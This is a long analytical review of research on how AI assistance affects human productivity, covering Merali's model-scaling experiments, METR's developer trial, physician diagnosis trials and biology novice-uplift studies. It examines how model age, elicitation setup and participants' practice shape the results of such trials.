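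A similar problem had appeared with older tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that a 2024 survey of tens of thousands of developers found personal productivity rising while organisations' software delivery got worse. A cause outside the model, such as too few reviewers, would explain why the problem persisted from one model generation to the next. But neither source is an experiment, and a model that wrote code good enough to need little checking could still remove the bottleneck.

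### Merali's experiments with models of different strength

Researchers can measure how much a better model helps by giving comparable people different models for the same tasks. Ali Merali has done this twice. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to no AI. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and earned a bonus for each translation that professional graders scored at 6 or more out of 7. The average time per text was 601 seconds without AI and 414 seconds with it, a ratio of 0.69.

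He then compared the models by the amount of computation used to train them, which tends to rise with capability. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with translators taking 12.3% less time and receiving grades 0.25 points higher. His alternative regression, on the logarithm of time, implies a smaller time reduction of about 9%. Translators who had been slower on a first text without AI cut their time by 21.1% for each tenfold increase, while faster ones cut theirs by 4.9%. The texts took only ten minutes each, and the models' training computation spanned a little over two tenfold increases, so the result may not hold for long projects or much larger models.

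The second experiment covered a wider range of work. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. He rejected about 90% of applicants after checking their experience and attention. Participants worked on tasks from their own profession, such as correcting a junior analyst's faulty report on a factory investment. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15 each, plus another $15 if an expert grader gave the work at least 5 out of 7. Merali again randomly assigned participants to one of 13 models or to no AI.

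His headline is that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. The estimate comes from an equation of this form:

log T = α + β·m + (differences between professions and tasks) + ε

T is the time taken, and m is the number of months from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the release of the participant's model. The estimated β, the change in ln T per month, is −0.0069. For a model released a year later, this multiplies the time taken by e^(12 × −0.0069) = 0.92, a reduction of 8%.

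Merali set m to zero for participants who had no AI, so the 8% combines the gain from having any AI with the gain from having a newer one. Suppose all 13 models saved the same amount of time. The people without AI would sit at month zero with longer times, and everyone with AI would sit at later months with shorter times. A line through these points would slope downwards even though newer models were no better than older ones.

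The result is weaker among AI users alone. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 6% less time, but the margin of error runs from roughly 16% less to 6% more. Merali's finding that computation accounts for 56% of the yearly gain and better algorithms for the other 44% depends on this uncertain estimate.

The basic benefit of AI also depends on the measure used. Earnings per minute rose by 81% after adjusting for profession and task, or about 50% without adjusting, but average time fell by only 6%, which could be chance. The results differ because a few very quick submissions can greatly raise average earnings per minute. Someone who finishes a $15 task in three minutes earns $5 a minute, several times the typical rate.

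### Analytical and agentic tasks

Merali separated analytical tasks, such as interpreting data or writing a report, from "agentic" ones, which needed several steps in other software, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and $0.34 on agentic ones. He reports that the time taken fell by 10.7% per year of model progress on analytical tasks but only 4.8% on agentic ones, and that the agentic trend could be due to chance.

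The difference in earnings is better supported than the difference in yearly progress. Once Merali accounts for participants' backgrounds, abilities and familiarity with AI, the yearly reductions are similar, at about 10.5% and 9.6%, though the agentic figure still can't be distinguished from zero. He also acknowledges that participants used a text chatbot with limited access to tools. It could tell them how to build a spreadsheet, but they had to do much of the building themselves. The claim that AI helps less with agentic tasks is therefore partly about a product from before people could hand such work to an agent, and it should become outdated quickly.

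Merali's results suggest that users limited the gains in quality. He also graded answers to the analytical tasks that the models wrote alone. Their scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in computation, and the strongest averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had, so those with the best models handed in worse work than the models produced alone. If that pattern is general, a newer model won't improve what people hand in until they learn when to leave its answer unchanged.

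The translators' results are a reason for doubt, because their grades did improve with stronger models. People may edit translations more sensibly than business reports, or the bonus may have mattered. Translators needed a 6 to earn it and the business professionals only a 5, and someone who already expects to pass has little reason to spend more time on quality.

### Other studies across model generations

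Few trials repeat one design with a newer model, so most of the evidence comes from looser comparisons. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI made them much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave law students either o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, or Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up source documents. Both clearly improved quality. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview according to an early version of the paper. The later trial suggests that a conclusion drawn from the first, that AI makes lawyers faster but no better, was out of date within a few years. But it had no group using GPT-4, so differences in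 students and tasks may explain part of the change.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) followed Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers run from a text terminal, in the week of 5 January 2026. The researchers used 461 days of earlier data and a comparison group of engineers who hadn't adopted the tools to predict how many pull requests the adopters would otherwise have merged each day. The adopters merged 29.4% more than predicted in February and 20.0% more in March and April. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that the boost from adopting Cursor in open-source projects faded within months. The drop at Microsoft was small enough to be chance, so the fading in the earlier study may have been specific to one tool or setting.

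Cui and colleagues estimated that the far weaker Copilot of 2022 and 2023 increased pull requests at Microsoft by 27.4%. The similar figure for the newer tools doesn't show that the tools failed to improve. Cui and colleagues compared engineers who had Copilot with engineers who mostly didn't, whereas by 2026 Microsoft's engineers had had access to Copilot for years, so the newer tools' gain probably came on top of Copilot's. The 2026 adopters also chose the tools themselves, and early adopters may differ from their colleagues in ways that past data can't capture.

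*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) is less encouraging. It followed the same developers before, during and after an event in June 2026 and found that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more merged pull requests per developer per week. Because the developers had no control over the event, keener people picking better models can't explain the result. However, the study covers only this measure over a short period. A stronger model might let someone take on harder changes without merging more of them, and a team with too few reviewers can't merge more code even if its members write it well.

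*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity, published from 2022 to 2025, and finds a gain of 0.33 standard deviations (0.09 to 0.58). When Maier and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of publication, the combined estimate settled near this value and did not rise as models improved. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of the gains.

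A running average is a poor way to detect recent change, though, because it combines each new study with all the old ones. If 15 studies average 0.33 and the next finds a gain of 1.0, the average rises only to about 0.37. The gain also varied widely by setting. It was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two could be zero. If newer models were tested in harder settings, the average could stay flat even if they helped more.

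### Why effects on work change more slowly than time horizons

Progress looks much faster when measured by METR's time horizon. Dubach gives METR's figures as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. The doubling time since 2023 is about 128 days, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. Even taken at face value, Merali's 8% yearly reduction in task time is a speedup of only about 1.09x a year, and at that rate halving the time a task takes would require more than eight years.

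The two rates measure different things. A time horizon rises when a model can do longer tasks alone. Merali's tasks all took under an hour, and an older model could already provide much of the help with them. Once a model can do a task, a newer one that can also handle day-long tasks adds little, because people still have to read the question, decide what they want and check the answer. Dubach adds that METR's benchmark tasks are cleaner than real production work, where progress may be slower. Nothing in these trials supports applying the growth of time horizons directly to a time ratio.

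Repeating a trial on the same kind of task can also miss part of the gain, because people change what they work on when some tasks become faster to do. METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speedup on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the increase in the value of their work. Under some simplifying assumptions, the increase in value is at least as large as the first speedup and at most as large as the second.

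For example, suppose a researcher spends six hours a day debugging and two making charts. AI makes charts four times faster and doesn't help with debugging. Her old day's work now takes 6.5 hours, a speedup of 1.23x. Since charts now take less time, she switches to five hours of debugging and three of charts. That new day's work would have taken 17 hours without AI, a speedup of 2.1x. The value of her day's work has risen by a factor between these two, because the extra charts are worth less to her than the work she used to prioritize. Repeating an old trial with her old tasks would measure the 1.23x speedup, even if a better model had changed her job considerably.

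### The objection that discounting is an excuse

People can dismiss almost any trial for testing an old model, because researchers rarely publish before a newer one exists. Someone who doesn't like a result can always wait for the next trial, which will also be out of date by the time it appears. If they believe AI speeds people up and use this objection to reject every result that suggests otherwise, their belief no longer depends on evidence.

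The record of optimistic expectations strengthens the objection. In METR's trial, the experts and the developers all predicted time savings that did not appear. Fortune (2026) reports research finding that about 95% of executives' sentences on AI and productivity described gains they expected in future, a share that has held steady since 2023. An economist quoted in the article compares AI with electricity, which took decades to affect productivity statistics. He may be right, but on that reasoning nobody could count disappointing data as evidence against AI for decades.

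One reply to the objection is that some findings have gone out of date, as the lawyers' quality results did. The failed forecasts also only partly support the objection. METR's experts were predicting the effect of tools that people were already using, and they got the size of that effect wrong. They weren't predicting how much the next model would add, which is a rate of change. Still, there is little reason to trust predictions about the future from people who misjudged the present by 50 percentage points or more, and the rates of change that trials have measured so far are modest or uncertain.

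A better defence is that an appeal to newer models can be made specific enough that later data could disprove it. Becker and colleagues partly did this in 2025, when they wrote that more reliable, faster or better set-up AI could speed up developers in the same setting. They published this before any later data were in, alongside a result that many people saw as unfavourable to AI. METR's own follow-up is too unreliable to confirm it.

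Anyone who discounts a trial's result because the model is old should state in advance what a repeat with a newer model would show, so that the judgment can be tested. Someone who thought in July 2025 that unreliable output had caused the slowdown could have predicted that similar developers using a model from the following year would accept well over half of its suggestions, spend under 5% of their time cleaning up after it, and finish tasks at a time ratio below 1. If the first two predictions came true but the ratio stayed above 1, unreliable output wasn't the main cause. If the ratio fell below 1 only on code that the developers didn't know well, familiarity would be the better explanation. The statement should include a date and describe what would make the repeat inconclusive, since participants may refuse to work without AI.

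Iacono suggests that researchers rerun a small set of cases on the new model, which takes less work than repeating the full trial. They would choose this "sentinel bridge" before the new model arrives, for example from tasks the old model barely passed or its most important failures. He also recommends deciding in advance what triggers the rerun, such as the release of a major successor, and publishing the outcome whether it weakens, reverses or confirms the original conclusion. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well a small set predicts the result of a full repeat. Rerunning the model alone also can't measure time saved, because that requires human participants.

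Favorable results need the same treatment. According to *Vibe Coding*, the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers is the roughly 55% gain from the 2022 Copilot trial, and Cui and colleagues' larger experiments found a gain about half that size. Anyone who sets aside METR's 19% slowdown because its tools are old should be even more reluctant to quote the 55%, which came from an older tool and an easier task. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) also warns about posts that present METR's follow-up as proof of an 18% boost.

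Treating favourable and unfavourable trials alike means applying the same assumed rate of progress to both and accepting what that rate implies. This doesn't necessarily shrink effects towards zero, because a newer model could raise the gain in a favourable trial as easily as it could erase the loss in an unfavourable one. A person who believes that a year of progress doubles programmers' speed should expect trials that were favourable in 2023 to find enormous gains if repeated in 2026. The increase of 20% to 29% in merged pull requests at Microsoft is hard to reconcile with that belief, even allowing for the help its engineers already had from older tools.

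## Checking how well the AI system was set up

A trial can understate what an AI system can do even when the model is new. How much people get out of a model depends on elicitation, and researchers settle much of that before the trial starts, when they choose the product, model, settings and instructions. A poor choice can hide abilities the model already has, and repeating the trial with a newer model in the same setup may hide them again.

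The product matters most when the work takes several steps, because an agent can try a change, check whether it worked and try again if it didn't, while someone using a chat window has to carry out each suggestion themselves. Researchers may also pick a model weaker than the best one available because it is cheaper or more popular, or give it a small computing budget, which limits how long it reasons before answering and how many attempts it gets.

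In biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a company may train its model to refuse some requests or add a filter that blocks them. A trial with these safeguards on measures the product the public can buy, but it is poor evidence of what someone could do after finding a way around them. Finally, participants who get no guidance may leave out much of the information the model needs.

### A checklist

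McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It asks for the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the elicitation techniques, and results under alternative test conditions. They wrote it for benchmarks, and it grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself. But most of its questions about the model also suit field trials:

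| What to check | What a weak setup looks like in a paper |
|---|---|
| Product and tools | Participants used a chat window for work that involves files, other software or many steps |
| Strength of the model | A product name with no model, a "mini" version, or a model the researchers chose for its price or popularity |
| Computing budget | No mention of reasoning settings, message limits or number of attempts |
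| Safeguards | No mention of refusals in a field where companies restrict answers |
| Guidance | Participants got an account and no training, or a few minutes of it |
| AI alone | No score for the AI doing the same tasks by itself |

A missing detail doesn't prove that the setup was weak, since researchers sometimes leave things out for security or commercial reasons. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that companies' reports on their models often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. When a report omits such details, a disappointing result is still evidence about that use of the model, but weak evidence about what the model can do.

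METR's trial used an up-to-date agent and included half an hour of training, so it does well on most of this list. The computing budget is the most doubtful item, because Becker and colleagues thought that using more computation on each request might have helped.

### Scoring the AI alone

A checklist can show that a setup might have limited a model's performance, but not by how much. Some studies measure the size of the effect by giving the same tasks to people without AI, people with AI, and the AI by itself. If the AI alone does far better than the people using it, they left much of its ability unused. If the AI alone also does badly, a better setup of the same kind wouldn't have produced a good result.

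The best-known example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult, unpublished cases from real patients. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in a chat window as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

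The physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers refined a single prompt over several rounds and then ran it three times on each case. Goh and colleagues think better prompting might explain the gap. Physicians may also have clung to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

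A later trial comes close to testing the prompting explanation. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 other physicians in December 2024 and January 2025, but replaced the open chat with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. A facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case. The system gave its own diagnosis and listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Some physicians saw the AI's opinion first, and others wrote down their own answers before consulting it.

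The size of the loss can be expressed as a fraction:

share of the gap closed = (people with AI − people without AI) ÷ (AI alone − people without AI)

For Goh and colleagues, this share is (76 − 74) ÷ (92 − 74), or about 11%. Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone, 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results, so their shares are ranges.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
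|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |

The AI alone scored no higher in the second trial than in the first, so a stronger model probably doesn't explain why the physicians gained more. The new workflow is the more likely cause, though the evidence has gaps. Everett and colleagues randomized physicians between the two AI workflows, not between AI and no AI. Their 75% comes from answers the "AI second" group wrote before consulting the AI, and a chance to revise an answer can raise a score by itself. The physicians in this trial also used AI more often in daily life than those in the first. In the "AI second" group, the AI seemed to copy some of the physician's ideas into its supposedly independent analysis, despite instructions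 not to.

Giving people a model in a plain chat window can still improve their answers. Members of the same research network ran *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* at about the same time, with 92 physicians and the same GPT-4 product, but asked about treatment instead of diagnosis. On those questions, the physicians with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a more recent trial with 68 students, the leading diagnosis was correct in 77.5% of answers with AI and 32.4% of answers without it.

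Students may gain more partly because they have fewer opinions of their own to defend. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *AI Knows Best?*, where people judged tutors' feedback. Non-tutors tended to follow the AI's advice, which was usually right, while experienced tutors often overrode it. Both studies suggest that a null result with experts may not hold for novices using the same system.

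### Where the answers got lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, traced the loss in more detail. From August to October 2024 they gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of an illness, written as if the reader had it. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

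Each model also got the full description and the same questions directly. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Model's side of the conversation | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss happened because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants' choices among them weren't much more accurate. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared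 with people who used one.

These figures overstate how much participants could have gained from using the models better when deciding what to do next. On that question, the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time and participants with AI less than 44.2% of the time, so even perfect use of the models would have left many people with the wrong advice. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25, who had less reason than a worried patient to describe symptoms carefully.

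Both trials tested models that were recent when the trials ran but are old now. GPT-4 was about 19 months old when Goh and colleagues' paper appeared, and GPT-4o was about 21 months old when Bean and colleagues' did. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, since newer models should know more medicine, but they doubt that this will necessarily help real users. Their doubt is reasonable, because GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. A newer model could help by asking better questions and by committing to one answer when the evidence supports it, but a test of medical knowledge would not measure either ability.

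They also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and the two groups' scores barely correlated across scenarios. So simulated users are not a reliable way to estimate how much performance drops when ordinary people use the system.

### The same gap in newer studies

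More recent studies also find this gap with other models and tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than the people using them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-mini did about 19 percentage points better than human raters on a mix of tasks. Combining the two gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, and the study was too small to distinguish that from zero. AI help improved people's accuracy only when the AI was right, so they weren't catching its mistakes.

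Most experiments find a smaller loss than Goh's or Bean's. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people with AI beat people without it by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Where the AI alone was better, people with AI did worse than it by 0.54. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis, finds that the best predictor of whether AI helps people is which of them does the task better alone. The score for the AI working alone is therefore useful even to a reader who cares only about people using AI, because people are likely to gain something when that score is higher than theirs.

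The fraction in the table above treats the AI's score as a ceiling, but people and AI working together can exceed it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that sent the cases the AI was least confident about to people, along with evidence the AI had gathered. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* likewise finds larger gains when people and AI handle different parts of a task.

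In METR's trial, by contrast, agents run alone on 18 real tasks often left code that still needed repair, so the slowdown probably didn't come mainly from developers ignoring good finished work. A better setup would have had to improve the agents' output, for instance by giving them more computation or more information about each project.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of a trial with new models and a fairly generous setup. It tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused, which matters for judging how dangerous a model is. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks with minimal instructions. The researchers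 randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The staff who graded the results didn't know who had used AI.

The participants with AI could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, which had come out the month before. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. All participants, including the group without AI, took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment.

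The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

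Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a positive result on the planned outcome would have been. Participants with AI got further into the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but quoting 1.4x without the interval overstates what the trial found.

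Some evidence suggests that participants didn't get everything they could from the models. Their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and 40% never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more weren't significantly more successful. This doesn't rule out poor elicitation, since people who are stuck may ask more questions. On another task the models often gave wrong answers, and a longer course in prompting might not have fixed that.

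This trial couldn't score the AI alone, because a chatbot can't do laboratory work by hand. It therefore lacks the comparison that showed how far Goh's physicians using AI fell short of the AI alone. Zhang's trial has that comparison for biology done at a computer, where AI helped people much more. The difference may be due to the physical work as much as to how people used the models. Zhang's trial also left the models' safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. This suggests that refusals weren't much of an obstacle, though a novice may not notice when an answer leaves out something important.

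An earlier pilot shows how much the choice of product can matter. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) first tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in and produce speech and video. Volunteers found it distracting, and it told them to press buttons that the equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to a text version of OpenAI's o1 model that could search the web at length, and the problem seemed to go away. In the pilot itself, three of five novices with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. Ten people are too few to show an effect, and experts helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes with writing a prompt.

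### How much elicitation a question needs

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thinks studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after a few years of improvement, which matters more for safety. Weak elicitation can make a model look safe when it isn't. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, although their setup was much stronger than most.

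Strong elicitation can instead lead buyers to expect too much from a tool. A hospital that plans to hand out chatbot accounts with no training should expect something like the 2 points in Goh and colleagues' trial, not the 18-point gap between physicians without AI and GPT-4 alone. If the hospital is willing to build a workflow and train people to use it, Everett and colleagues' 7 to 10 points are a better guide. Even those may be too high for a busy ward, because the physicians had a facilitator on hand and other clinicians had already collected and written up the relevant facts about each patient, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

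A team can always spend more on computation, write another tool or refine the prompt again, so a claim about what the system could do means little without a statement of how much effort went into eliciting that performance. Critics who blame a weak setup, like those who appeal to newer models, should have to name a specific improvement and estimate its effect. An AI-alone score can sometimes settle whether the setup was to blame. If the model alone does no better than people without it, critics who blame the prompt need evidence that another prompt raises the model's own score.

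Forecasters may need evidence from both strong elicitation and ordinary use. Strong elicitation helps them estimate how fast an AI company could move, while the effect on the wider economy depends more on ordinary use. Ordinary use can catch up without users learning anything if companies build good elicitation into their products. Everett and colleagues did this on a small scale, so their physicians only had to paste in a case.

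## Checking how practised the participants were and how long the study ran

A well-designed product can do some of the user's work, as Everett and colleagues' diagnostic partner did, but people still get better at using most tools with practice. They have to learn which tasks to hand over, how much to explain, and when to do the work themselves. A learning curve describes how performance changes with practice, and a trial measures people on one stretch of it.

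Suppose tasks take 20% longer with a new tool during a person's first 50 hours' worth of work and 20% less time after that. A trial covering 20 hours' worth of work per person would give a time ratio of 1.2. One covering 200 hours' worth would give 0.9, because (50 × 1.2 + 150 × 0.8) ÷ 200 = 0.9. The shorter trial could not show the ratio of 0.8 for practised users, and the longer one would show it only if the researchers reported the later hours separately.

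A short trial can also make a tool look better than it is. People may use a new tool eagerly and on the jobs that suit it best, then lose interest when it fails on harder ones. Other people may also take longer to understand and change AI-written code for years after it was written, and a month-long trial would miss most of that extra time. So a study's short length alone isn't enough to tell whether its result is too low or too high.

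### Hours of Cursor use in METR's trial

Of the developers in METR's trial, 93% had used tools like ChatGPT before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. In a training session, METR checked that each developer could get Cursor to edit files in their own project, accept the changes and go back to an earlier version. The researchers gave occasional feedback afterwards.

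Becker and colleagues looked for signs that inexperience had caused the slowdown and found few. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and earlier use of Copilot or web chatbots made no visible difference either. Leaving out each developer's earliest AI-allowed tasks, up to the first eight, barely changed the result. The unfamiliar editor didn't seem to matter either, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI.

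The researchers then grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor, both before and during the trial. Up to 50 hours, more experience didn't clearly reduce the slowdown. Above 50 hours, tasks went faster with AI. This result attracted the most attention, but in the paper as first published it came from a single developer.

Commentators gave different figures for that developer's gain. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) puts it at around 25%, while The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports a 38% increase in speed. The figures nearly agree if the first is a cut in time, which would be a speedup of about 1.33x, compared with 1.38x for the second.

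METR later added a footnote to the paper. According to *Reading the METR Productivity Study*, a second developer told METR that they had under-reported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. That developer was slower with AI. The most experienced group therefore consists of two people with opposite results, which cannot support a claim about experience in either direction. The correction also shows that self-reported hours can be unreliable even in a small trial whose researchers spoke to every participant.

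The checks on learning during the trial are also weaker than they look. Sixteen developers did 136 AI-allowed tasks, or 8.5 each, at an average of about two hours per task. That gave a typical participant around 17 hours of practice, so a newcomer to Cursor had little chance of reaching 50 hours before the trial ended. Dropping everyone's first eight AI-allowed tasks removes most of the data, and what remains comes mainly from the developers who did the most tasks.

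These checks are evidence against a quick learning effect, in which people start badly and improve within a dozen hours, but they can't rule out a slower one. Becker and colleagues likewise conclude only that a lack of basic skills that people can learn quickly probably didn't cause the slowdown.

### The dispute over inexperience

The software engineer Simon Willison argued that inexperience was the main explanation. He suspected that AI-assisted programming is hard enough to learn that developers asked to build it into their usual way of working slow down while they learn. He pointed out that one of the people who gained most from AI was among those with the most Cursor experience, a reasonable observation before the second developer came forward.

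Someone who had advised METR on its statistics answered this kind of criticism in a comment that appears in the newsletter thezvi. At the end of the trial, 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better as Cursor users. This is weak evidence, because the same developers wrongly believed AI had sped them up. METR's staff also judged the developers' Cursor use favourably from screen recordings, which is stronger evidence, although it depends on how well the staff used Cursor themselves. METR had told its expert forecasters that only 25% of developers would have Cursor experience, and they still predicted a large speedup. That suggests the experts didn't expect a steep learning curve, but they were wrong about the result, so there may still have been one. The commenter accepted that another 100 hours with Cursor could plausibly have changed the outcome.

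One participant, who maintains a browser engine of about a million lines of JavaScript, published a detailed account of his 19 tasks. He had hardly any experience with coding agents, partly because his employer barred staff from using most outside AI tools at work. He still doubted that inexperience was a major cause, because he thought agent mode wasn't hard to learn and felt that METR's short training and some reading beforehand were enough. He put more weight on the project itself. The agents didn't follow its conventions even with examples in neighbouring files, and when he asked them to implement a web standard, they tended to reproduce an older version from their training data.

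His account also partly supports the other side. For repetitive test-writing, he refined his prompt until the agent produced three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. He decided against writing standing instructions for the project or building extra tools for the agent because he doubted the effort would be worthwhile for nine AI-allowed tasks over a few weekends. He thought it would have been worthwhile if he could have used such agents in his day job.

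The time needed to set up a tool is easy to confuse with the time needed to learn it. Suppose it takes five hours to write good instructions for a project, and they save 15 minutes on every task afterwards. It takes 20 tasks to recover the five hours. Nine tasks would recover only two and a quarter hours, so a sensible participant in a trial of that length would skip the instructions, while a sensible employee who will use the tool all year would write them in the first week. A short trial can therefore understate the long-run gain even if the participants are already skilled.

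Other, smaller lessons also take time to learn. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* had often lost the time AI saved him by looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, though he says he was more conscientious during the trial. He discovered only later that Cursor could ring a bell when the AI was done. He also kept correcting the same small violations of coding conventions, many of which he could have prevented with stored instructions.

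### Customer support agents over several months

Programmers in METR's trial used AI for a few hours at a time. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed people who used it on the job every day for months. The study covered 5,172 customer support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. A tool built on GPT-3 monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Its developer trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best performers.

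The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Workers got access after a three-hour online session, and only two trainers ran these sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's performance after getting the tool with the change over the same months among workers without it. Managers chose when each worker started, so the design is weaker than random assignment, though a randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results.

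Access to the tool raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 0.30, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level through the end of the data. For the average worker, a two-month study would have found about the same effect as a longer one.

The difference from Cursor is probably in what the user has to do. A support worker read a suggestion and decided whether to send it. A programmer using Cursor had to decide which part of a task to delegate, describe it, and check a change that might span several files. A study needs to run longer when users have more to learn, and they have more to learn with a coding agent than with a chat assistant that suggests answers unprompted.

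Workers kept following more of the tool's suggestions even though the average gain stopped growing after the second month. They followed 38% of suggestions overall. The third who followed the fewest at first, under 20%, had increased their rate by more than half by the fifth month. Staff with over a year in the job were more sceptical than newer staff at first but caught up in the same period. Workers who followed suggestions closely in their first month gained nearly 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. Following the advice probably wasn't the whole cause of that difference, because the average gain would then have kept growing as people followed more of it. Perhaps the tool was best suited to the workers who followed it closely early on.

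For new employees, the length of the study mattered much more, because the tool helped them learn the job. After two months, workers who had AI from their first day solved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. A one-week trial would have missed most of this effect.

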